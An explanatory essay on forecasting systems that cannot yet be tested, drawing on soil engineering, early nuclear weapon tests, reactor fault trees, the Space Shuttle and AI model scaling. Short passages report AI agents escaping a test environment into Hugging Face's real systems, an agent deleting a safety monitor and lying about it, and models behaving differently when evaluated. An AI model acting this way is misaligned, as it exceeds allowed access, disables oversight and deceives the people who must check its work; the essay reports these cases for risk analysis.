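# Forecasting the behaviour of systems that cannot yet be tested

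## What it means to forecast a system that cannot be tested

Engineers and scientists often have to judge how a system will behave before anyone can test it. They measure something else, such as a scale model, an older design or a sample of the raw material, and use the results to infer how the system will behave. Designers of dams, reactors and spacecraft have long worked this way. The companies that build large AI models now have to do it too, with much less practice.

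One example is the next model from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, would start in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if its safety work has not come far enough by then. No incident forced the delay. Lotz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment (how well its conduct fits human intentions).

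Nobody can query this model yet, but Anthropic has the scores of its earlier models. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that the company's smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It is therefore a fairly safe guess that the new model will beat the old one at most such tasks. It is harder to predict by how much, and harder still to predict whether the model will acquire some ability that no earlier one had, or how it will behave once it has tools and users.

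The outcome also depends partly on choices nobody has made yet. In a passage that Lotz quotes, Amodei argues that the risk of someone misusing an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. Forecasting that harm therefore involves predicting what the developers will do.

### Why direct measurement fails

Anthropic's model cannot be measured because it does not exist yet. Many systems that do exist cannot be measured either.

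Sometimes a system cannot be tested safely because the test itself would do the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. About 700 agents took part, according to a METR investigation cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a far graver version of this problem before the Trinity test of 1945.

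Tests can also miss a behaviour because it is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. If the public then has ten million conversations a day, the model will give about ten dangerous answers a day.

Other systems cannot be fully tested because no laboratory can reproduce the conditions of use. To judge whether a clay slope will hold, an engineer compresses small samples of the clay. Morgenstern, a geotechnical engineer (one who works with soil and rock) at the University of Alberta, has stressed in a lecture that fissures and joints can have an overwhelming influence on how such ground behaves. A fist-sized sample may contain no fissures or joints. AI developers have a similar difficulty because no test set anticipates every request the public will make.

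Some systems react to being tested. An AI model, for example, may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more of it in coming models (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

A single system can present several of these obstacles. When Anthropic finishes training its model, the first obstacle will disappear but the others will remain, so forecasting the model's behaviour will still be necessary.

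### The five parts of a forecast

Geotechnical engineers have thought harder about prediction than most, because they cannot order their main material, the ground, to specification. Negro, Karlsrud and colleagues (2009) point out in *Prediction, monitoring and evaluation of performance of geotechnical structures* that nature defines the ground and the engineer can only investigate it. One geotechnical forecast shows all the parts of a prediction.

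Kansai International Airport stands on an artificial island in Osaka Bay, and the island is sinking into the clay beneath it. Potts, in *Technical session 1f*, a review of papers from a 2005 conference, describes how Akai and Tanaka forecast the depth it will reach. Their *target quantity*, the number they wanted to predict, was the total settlement in 2043, 49 years after the airport opened. What they had was a *proxy*, something an engineer can measure now and use in place of the target: nine years of settlement readings, together with tests on the uppermost layer of clay. To get from the readings to 2043 they needed a *bridging model*, the formula, theory or assumption that turns a proxy into a forecast. They chose a hyperbola. In its usual form it gives the settlement s after a time t as

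s(t) = t / (a + b·t)

where the engineer picks a and b to fit the readings. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens towards a ceiling of 1/b.

The answer was 14.3 metres. The *statement of uncertainty* was half a metre either way at a reliability index of 1 and one metre either way at an index of 2, where the index counts standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true figure should fall within half a metre of the answer about two times in three, and within one metre about nineteen times in twenty. The fifth part is the *later check*, here a measurement in 2043.

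Most of the risk comes from the bridging model. Potts also reviews work by Lansivaara, who observed that t·(ds/dt), time multiplied by the rate of sinking, becomes roughly constant after a few years. If that constant is S, settlement then grows as S·ln t, which has no upper limit. A hyperbola and a logarithm can stay close for nine years and then diverge over the next forty. Akai and Tanaka's error bands account for ambiguity in the readings and the soil tests, but not for doubt about the shape of the curve.

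### Lambe's classes and the blind forecast

When a calculation matches what happened, whether the match means anything depends on what the forecaster knew at the time. "Predictions in soil engineering", which the British Geotechnical Association lists as the engineer T. W. Lambe's 1973 Rankine Lecture, classifies predictions by when they are made. A Class A prediction comes before the event, a Class B prediction during it and a Class C prediction after it. Lambe added a 1 (B1, C1) where the predictor already had results, though engineers often drop the numeral and use "Class C" for any calculation made after the result is known.

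The distinction matters because an engineer modelling soft clay must choose many inputs, including the clay's stiffness, its strength and how easily water passes through it. Someone who has seen the outcome can pick values that reproduce it. The match then shows that such values exist, but not that the engineer could have found them beforehand. Potts makes this complaint about a study of three reclaimed islands in Osaka Bay. The authors did their calculations after the observations. Because they did not explain how they chose the inputs or how sensitive the results were to them, Potts found their conclusions hard to judge. For two of the islands, field readings began only after construction had started, and the authors aligned the first reading with their own model's curve, which biased the comparison in the model's favour.

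Earlier predictions for the Ballina bypass in New South Wales, Australia, had proved inaccurate, so a research centre at the University of Newcastle built a three-metre-high embankment on the soft clay there, tested the soil thoroughly and invited engineers to predict how the ground would move without seeing the measurements. It also asked them to comment on their own uncertainty, according to the Australian Geomechanics Society's *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*. Lim, Pineda and colleagues, in *Predicted and measured behaviour of an embankment on PVD-improved Ballina clay*, report that their Class A predictions disagreed in part with the measured settlement and with the rate at which water pressure in the clay fell. Adding creep, the slow compression of clay under a constant load, to a model of such an embankment after the field data had arrived markedly improved the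 predicted settlement. This is useful knowledge about clay, but it is not evidence that the improved model would correctly predict the behaviour of the next embankment, which would have to be tested with another Class A prediction.

Whether the forecaster knows the outcome matters more than whether it has already happened. An engineer who predicts a settlement measured last year, without having seen the figure, takes the same risk of being wrong as one who predicts a future settlement. The useful category is therefore the *blind forecast*, which the forecaster fixes before seeing the outcome. AI research has produced few blind forecasts. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should study how models change during training, criticizes researchers for describing trained models in great detail but rarely committing in advance to predictions of what a model will do.

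### Accuracy, calibration and the rule to beat

*Accuracy* is how close the forecast came to the outcome. Morgenstern grades engineering predictions by their distance from the actual value: within 5% is excellent, within 15% good, within 25% fair, within 50% poor, and anything further is bad. If Kansai has sunk 15.3 metres by 2043, at the outer edge of the wider error band, the forecast of 14.3 metres will still be good on this scale.

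*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A single outcome can hardly establish calibration, so we will learn little about it from Kansai. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested forecasts of when, during training, a language model acquires induction heads, which are internal circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The researchers froze their forecasting rule, trained ten new models in a configuration they had not used before, and scored the rule once. All ten outcomes fell inside the forecast intervals.

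This is a rare, properly blind result, but it rests on only ten intervals. Intervals that contain the true value 80% of the time would still contain all ten true values about one time in nine. A forecaster can achieve calibration by making the intervals too wide to be useful, which scoring formulas are partly designed to penalise. Induction heads are also a long way from the abilities that worry people about large models.

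A method should also beat a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule such as "no change". *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict how the scores in a run would move and compared their predictions with the rule that the score stays at its last value. Across eight collections of runs, no forecaster beat that rule overall. On a scale where the baseline scores zero, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored −0.05, both with error ranges that include zero. The models predicted gains where scores stayed flat. They did beat the baseline on one collection, Gome, but a forecaster could know the horizontal axis of its curves only after the run had finished. Without Gome, the two models' overall scores drop to −0.22 and −0.15.

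Someone who cannot wait for new outcomes can run a *backtest*, which tries a method on past cases using only data from before each outcome. Potts describes one at Murro, a test embankment in Finland. Lansivaara took the first year of settlement readings and used three methods to predict the next 9.4 years. The method based on the constant S agreed well with the measurements, and Lansivaara judged it superior to the other two. One of those two used a hyperbola, as Akai and Tanaka did at Kansai. This should lower confidence in the 14.3 metres, but only somewhat, because they had nine years of readings to fit and the Murro test allowed one. Lansivaara was also promoting the winning method and could already see the later Murro readings. A backtest protects against using later data in the fit, but much less against choosing a case or settings that suit a favoured method.

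### Inside the data and beyond it

A forecaster *interpolates* when the new case lies between cases already measured, and *extrapolates* when it lies outside them. Predicting the settlement of a four-metre embankment from records of three-metre and five-metre ones on the same clay is interpolation. Predicting the settlement at Kansai in 2043 is extrapolation, and so is predicting the behaviour of a model larger than any that exists.

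Extrapolation goes wrong when something that held steady within the data changes outside it. Ravaska, another of the engineers whose papers Potts reviews, proposed the formula s = a·t^b for settlement over time, with b usually near 0.5, so the ground sinks about twice as far in four times the time. Three readings are enough to fit it, and it did as well as Lansivaara's method on field records. But it works only within one stage of settlement. While the load is squeezing water out of the clay, early readings predict later ones; once creep takes over, the engineer has to fit a and b again to readings from the new stage. A bridging model's *domain of validity* is the range of systems and conditions for which someone has shown it to work, and an engineer cannot tell where that range ends from a close fit to the early readings.

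A change in size can take a forecast outside the domain, just as the passage of time can. Negro and colleagues report that Cerato and Lutenegger found engineers cannot directly apply the results of most small model footings (the pads on which a building rests) to full-sized ones, because the average stress in the ground differs with the size of the pad. A small test in sand as dense as the site's gives the wrong answer for a large footing, so the test sand has to be looser.

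A case may also fall within the range of the data on one variable and outside it on another. For example, an AI model may be no bigger than its predecessors but trained with a new method. The pace of progress is a variable too. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace doubled within a year, a forecast that assumed the old pace would have underestimated how much progress it made.

### What a forecaster needs to know about AI models

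In pretraining, a model processes an enormous quantity of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and a *scaling law* is a fitted formula relating performance to compute, model size or quantity of data. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

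OpenAI published some of its own losses in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on code that OpenAI had held back from training. If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. A later model began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%.

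Most people care about *downstream performance*, a model's score on tasks that matter to somebody, rather than loss itself. Developers usually measure it with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Loss predicts downstream performance only loosely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier findings that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, and that only a minority of scaling laws for downstream performance extrapolate reliably.

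Pachocki has nonetheless used loss to forecast, expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds, in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, that he does not know what they will be. Compared with the Kansai forecast, this one has a proxy (the loss) and a bridging model (extrapolation from recent progress) but no definite target quantity, so nobody can attach a probability to it or say what observation would prove it wrong. It would also be hard to apply to Anthropic's next model because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token for reasons unrelated to ability.

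*Post-training* follows pretraining. Developers use it to teach the model to follow instructions and to give the kinds of answer people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that post-training can substantially shift downstream performance with no change in pretraining compute. A forecast from compute alone therefore leaves out a large part of what shapes the finished model. *Deployment* is when the developer puts the model to use, with whatever tools, safeguards and users it then has.

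A forecaster also has to distinguish *capability*, what a model can do when it tries, from *propensity*, what it tends to do in use. The Vanguard USA reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Deleting code takes no remarkable capability, but deleting a safety monitor and then lying about it is a matter of propensity, and a coding benchmark would have given a forecaster very little warning of it.

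## Calculated forecasts for weapons, reactors and spacecraft before first use

Akai and Tanaka fitted their Kansai forecast to nine years of readings from the island. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no such record, because nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion, so they worked from theory and laboratory measurements of the parts. Reactor and spacecraft engineers now routinely use the same approach. They find out how each part behaves, write down how the parts combine, and calculate what the whole will do.

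### Trinity, 1945

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes how Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, calculated the yield of a nuclear bomb, which is the energy of the explosion expressed as a weight of TNT. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, and Richard Feynman developed an equation for the share of the nuclear fuel that would undergo fission. Human "computers" and punched-card machines did the arithmetic, and hundreds of experiments supplied measurements.

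The laboratory trusted this kind of reasoning completely for one of its two designs, the uranium bomb. Its staff tested every component, and the military used the bomb in combat without a full-scale test. The plutonium bomb was more complicated, and most of the laboratory's leaders would not rely on calculation for it. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, spoke of the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a practical device.

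Even a full-size rehearsal could mislead, because the forecast depended on how physicists analysed the measurements. Two days before the Trinity test in July 1945, Edward Creutz fired a copy of the device that contained no plutonium. The first results suggested that the real device would fail. Within hours, Hans Bethe reanalysed the same measurements and concluded that it would most likely work.

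On 10 July 1945, six days before the Trinity test, the laboratory put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. The test plans assumed between 100 and 10,000 tons, and the safety precautions allowed for 20,000. The scientists also ran a betting pool, and most of their guesses were low. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reputedly took 200 tons, though Science Musings (1992) gives his bet as 300 and Hans Bethe's as 8,000. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, bet on about 1,000. He later said in an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had no confidence in the physicists' yield calculations. Edward Teller picked about 45,000. Isidor Rabi, a consultant who joined the pool late, took 18,000 because the low numbers were already taken.

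Rabi won with a guess of 18 kilotons (thousands of tons), but the accuracy of that guess depends on which estimate of the yield is used. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) gives the official yield as 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 from 1963, and a Los Alamos team put it at 24.8, give or take 2, in 2021. On Morgenstern's scale for engineering predictions, Rabi's guess was therefore excellent by the 1945 figure, good by the 1963 figure and poor by the 2021 figure.

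The yield is hard to determine because chemists have to infer it from debris. They compare the products of fission with the leftover plutonium in trinitite, the glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert sand. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, explain that the original samples disagreed by about 20%, and that many of the useful fission products decayed within months, so nobody could measure them again. The 2021 team instead measured the stable atoms that those products had turned into. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, obtained only 9.1 kilotons, give or take 4.5, from four pieces of trinitite bought from a dealer. This result does little to challenge the higher figures, because Norman and colleagues attribute it to only part of the device's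 energy and acknowledge that one of their simplifying assumptions makes it too low.

The 4,000-ton forecast was too low by a factor of about five or six, depending on the official figure used. The explosion also exceeded the 20,000 tons that the safety precautions allowed for, if either of the later assessments is right. The man who made the most accurate bet had picked his number for reasons unrelated to physics, so when one forecaster out of many turns out to be right, that forecaster may have been lucky.

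### Castle Bravo, 1954

By 1954 the American designers had data from dozens of explosions, but they still badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The device was thermonuclear, meaning that it got much of its energy from fusion, and it produced 15 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The forecast was 5 to 6 megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and 4 to 8 according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008).

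The designers left out a reaction. According to Ord and colleagues, they assumed that lithium-7, one of the ingredients of the fuel, would contribute very little, but it supplied most of the energy. Better measurements of the reactions in the model would not have helped. The usual way of calculating error bars, varying each input within its plausible range to see how much the answer changes, would not have helped either, because a missing reaction has no input to vary.

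The designers' worst-case forecast was better. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the scientists running the test had asked for an upper limit as well as a most probable yield. They received the limit by radio on 18 February, eleven days before the explosion, and the yield of 15 megatons fell within it. The task force used the upper limit to plan the protection of people and the most probable yield to plan the protection of equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, privately assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

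Radioactive fallout from the Bravo test overexposed about 665 islanders downwind, and a Japanese fisherman also died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the yield had matched the forecast, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the yield. The cloud from a 7-megaton test in the same series climbed to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes, not very different from Bravo's. At the briefing before the test, the planners had worried about low-altitude winds blowing towards Rongelap. They correctly judged that these winds would not carry debris that far, but debris from the top of the cloud did arrive.

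Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, so they had some reason to judge the planners leniently. But the radio message is a dated record, and the comparison with the 7-megaton cloud is persuasive. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the islanders would have been about as badly off even with a perfect forecast of the yield. The islanders' safety depended on where the fallout would land, a second target quantity that needed its own bridging model.

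### Whether the air would burn

In 1942 Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere, a possibility that no test could safely check. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the worry to Bethe and other colleagues, and they concluded that it could not happen. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists set out the calculation.

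Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses energy by radiating it away. The three scientists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out however hot the air was at the start. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at its lowest. They added that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much, and that even then the air would lose energy in another way that would stop the reaction.

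The safety factor of 1.6 allowed for error in the assumed fusion rate of nitrogen nuclei, which nobody had measured at such temperatures. The scientists had chosen a generous rate, and the true one could have been half as high again without changing the conclusion. But the factor did not allow for a slip in the algebra, a misunderstanding of how hot air radiates, or a reaction that nobody had thought of. Eight years later, Castle Bravo's designers, who worked at the same laboratory, overlooked a reaction that made their forecast wrong by a factor of two or three. The report's closing remarks described its argument as complex, its experimental basis as unsatisfactory, and further work as highly desirable.

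Emilio Segrè, one of the physicists at Trinity, asked his colleagues whether they were sure that the atmosphere would not catch fire. They assured him that they were, but "they can always make a slip," he recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's programme. In the same programme, the historian James Hershberg says that the scientists put the odds of disaster at 3 in 10 million and accepted them. That number cannot have come from the energy budget alone, because turning a ratio of 1.6 into a probability requires judging how likely it is that the assumed rates were much too low or that the analysis missed something. The 1946 report does not attempt this.

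Physicists have revisited the question several times since and have always reached the same answer. Their later evidence includes some that does not depend on the original calculation. Some stars contain the necessary nuclei at high temperatures and have had billions of years to burn them, yet astronomers have never seen signs of the abnormally fast nitrogen reaction that ignition would require.

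### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, turned Segrè's worry into a formula. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The probability that a decision-maker wants is

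P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Now suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would still be unlikely if there were one, at one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the first calculation more precise would barely change the total. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

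Oppenheimer made a similar reservation in a letter a week after Trinity. He estimated a 6% chance that the next plutonium bomb would yield less than 5,000 tons and a 2% chance that it would yield less than 1,000. He added that the yield should not fall much below 1,000 tons unless some component malfunctioned, but he gave no probability of a malfunction.

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into the theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation, so that an analyst can look for flaws in each. For a failed theory they cite Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming the planet. Castle Bravo is their example of a failed model. Their example of a calculation error is a NASA spacecraft that was lost at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected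 metric ones.

As evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital dosing errors, at 1 to 2%. Both figures are weak guides to the reliability of a physics calculation that many experts have checked. The paper's best evidence is a calculation made before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York State. Physicists put the risk that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

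The safety argument had a gap because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. When they corrected for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. The example supports the claim that expert safety arguments can contain serious flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

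This is why the probability of catastrophe given a flaw matters so much, and it is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. The worked example used one in a thousand only as an illustration. If the probability were one in ten million, the second term would be one in ten billion and the report's own figure would dominate again. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so the dispute is over which values to put into it.

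Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They agree that this holds in general, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can barely fall, while it could rise a great deal. Another objection is that the reasoning applies to their own paper. They accept this and show that it changes little. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% weight on one in a million gives a risk of about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original.

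A third objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. The reply is that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This works less well for a collider or a bomb, where somebody has described a mechanism and the analyst has to judge how plausible it is.

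*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* supports their view in a later case. The 2017 paper notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the European particle accelerator, would produce a disastrous black hole. Such a number is little use to a judge deciding whether to stop an experiment, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

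Adding an independent argument for safety helps more than making a calculation more precise. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For atmospheric ignition, the evidence from stars serves as an independent argument. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two teams may use the same nuclear data or overlook the same thing. Reactor engineers faced the same difficulty with machines.

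### Fault trees and event trees

A nuclear power station is supposed to survive the failure of any one part, so to estimate how often it will have a serious accident, engineers have to combine the failure rates of many parts, most of which they can test. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each line of defence works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those defences and works backwards to its causes. Engineers add the probabilities of the causes if any one of them is enough (which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small), and multiply them if several things have to fail together.

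A simplified example, with invented numbers, is a plant that loses grid power once every ten years on average. During an outage, it needs at least one of two diesel generators to keep its cooling pumps running.

1. The fault tree for one generator has two causes: its starter fails (0.006) or its fuel supply does (0.004). Either is enough, so the generator fails 0.010 of the time.
2. The plant loses all emergency power only if both generators fail. If their failures are unrelated, the probability is 0.010 × 0.010, or 0.0001.
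3. The event tree then asks whether grid power returns before the batteries run out. Suppose it does not in one case in five.
4. The rate of core damage (damage to the reactor's fuel) is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.2, or one in 500,000 per year.

The second step is the weak one, because both generators may have come from the same factory, the same technician may have serviced them on the same day, and they may stand in the same basement. If 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the probability of losing both is 0.0005 from shared causes plus about 0.0001 from separate ones.

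| | Unrelated failures | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both generators fail | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Grid power does not return in time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Core damage, per year | 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 85,000 |

A shared cause that accounts for only one failure in twenty makes the accident about six times as likely. A third generator would cut the risk a hundredfold if failures were unrelated, but it cuts the risk by only about 15% when the shared cause would disable all three. Moving one generator out of the basement would reduce it much more.

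### The Reactor Safety Study against the record

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full-scale use of these methods on nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that built trees for two American plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The team's comparison of the danger to the public from 100 such plants with the danger from meteorites attracted a lot of attention.

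In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and two months later part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

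American power reactors had by then run for about 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%. The accident therefore counts against the estimate, but one accident cannot show that the estimate was wrong. The United States has since accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years with no second core melt at a commercial plant. The study's rate implies 0.2 core melts in 4,000 reactor-years, so one is only mildly surprising.

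The worldwide record looks worse. By the end of 2011 power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with severe accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of accidents in that time was about 0.7, and the chance of three or more was roughly 4%. But Chernobyl was a Soviet design quite unlike the two plants in the study, so the comparison mainly shows that people were not entitled to apply the figure outside its domain of validity.

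Rasmussen's study was more successful at identifying what could go wrong. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island was an accident of that type. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators together, and three cores melted. Because the three meltdowns had a common cause, they should not be counted as independent failures.

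### The Space Shuttle

Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

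The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two orbiters were lost, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. That is about one loss in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses over those 135 flights was about 39% by the engineers' figure and about one in a million by the managers'.

A baseline forecast would also have done well. Feynman reported that a range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring this down to a little under one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The managers had reasoned in part that a vehicle carrying people must be very reliable, and did not derive their figure from a tree or from test data.

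Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what the agency had learned to reconstruct the risk at each stage. They put the chance of losing the crew at roughly one in ten on the first flights and about one in 90 on the last. If the risk was one in ten on every flight before Challenger, the chance of completing all 24 safely was about 8%, so the successes that reassured the managers owed a good deal to luck. The reconstruction is a Class C prediction in Lambe's terms, made in hindsight by analysts who knew which parts had failed, but it is still a useful warning of how much a first forecast can leave out.

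Challenger's last flight was also an extrapolation, because the morning of the launch was colder than any on which a Shuttle had flown. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets, including Roger Boisjoly, argued that the rubber seals might not work in the cold. They could not give a probability, and NASA's managers treated the lack of a number as a reason to go ahead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that there were no large statistical trials to draw on, and argues that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice.

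### Judging weapons without exploding them

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but its laboratories still have to state every year whether the weapons in the stockpile would work. As the weapons age, they become less like the designs that the laboratories tested. The laboratories assess them using computer models, non-nuclear experiments and the old test data. The revision of the Trinity yield is of some practical interest because modern physics calculations still use the numbers from past tests, as Hugh Selby, who leads the radiochemical assessment team at Los Alamos, told Hutterer.

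The laboratories organise the evidence by margin and uncertainty. For each stage that must work, they estimate the minimum value it needs and the value they expect it to reach. The margin, M, is the difference between the two. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the estimates might be. If a stage needs 100 units of energy and is expected to receive 130, M is 30. If U is 15, the ratio M/U is 2. A ratio comfortably above 1 is a reason for confidence.

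A committee of the US National Academies examined the method in 2009 and judged the framework sound and valuable, but criticized the laboratories for not defining, calculating and documenting their uncertainties consistently. Two laboratories that define uncertainty differently could both report a ratio of 2 for the part in the example. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the 15 units are one standard deviation, the part will fail about one time in 44. If the 15 units are two standard deviations, it will fail about one time in 30,000.

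There is also no agreed way to calculate the reliability of a whole weapon from a list of ratios, because it depends on whether the errors at different stages are related. Analysts can measure the margin to a threshold only if someone has already thought of that threshold. The safety factor of 1.6 for the atmosphere was a similar ratio and had the same limitation.

### Risk models of AI misuse

In 2025 researchers began to apply these methods to AI systems, mostly to estimate how much a model would help criminals. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, started with a pilot study. Experts looked at a model's results on Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security exercises, and estimated the probability that an attacker using that model would succeed at particular steps of an attack. In December SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps, such as getting into a network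 and moving through it, and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. Multiplying these factors gives an annual loss of $20 million. If an AI model raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, the loss more than triples, to about $68 million. SaferAI's researchers gave each factor a range rather than a single value and repeated the multiplication many times with random draws from those ranges, which produced a range of results.

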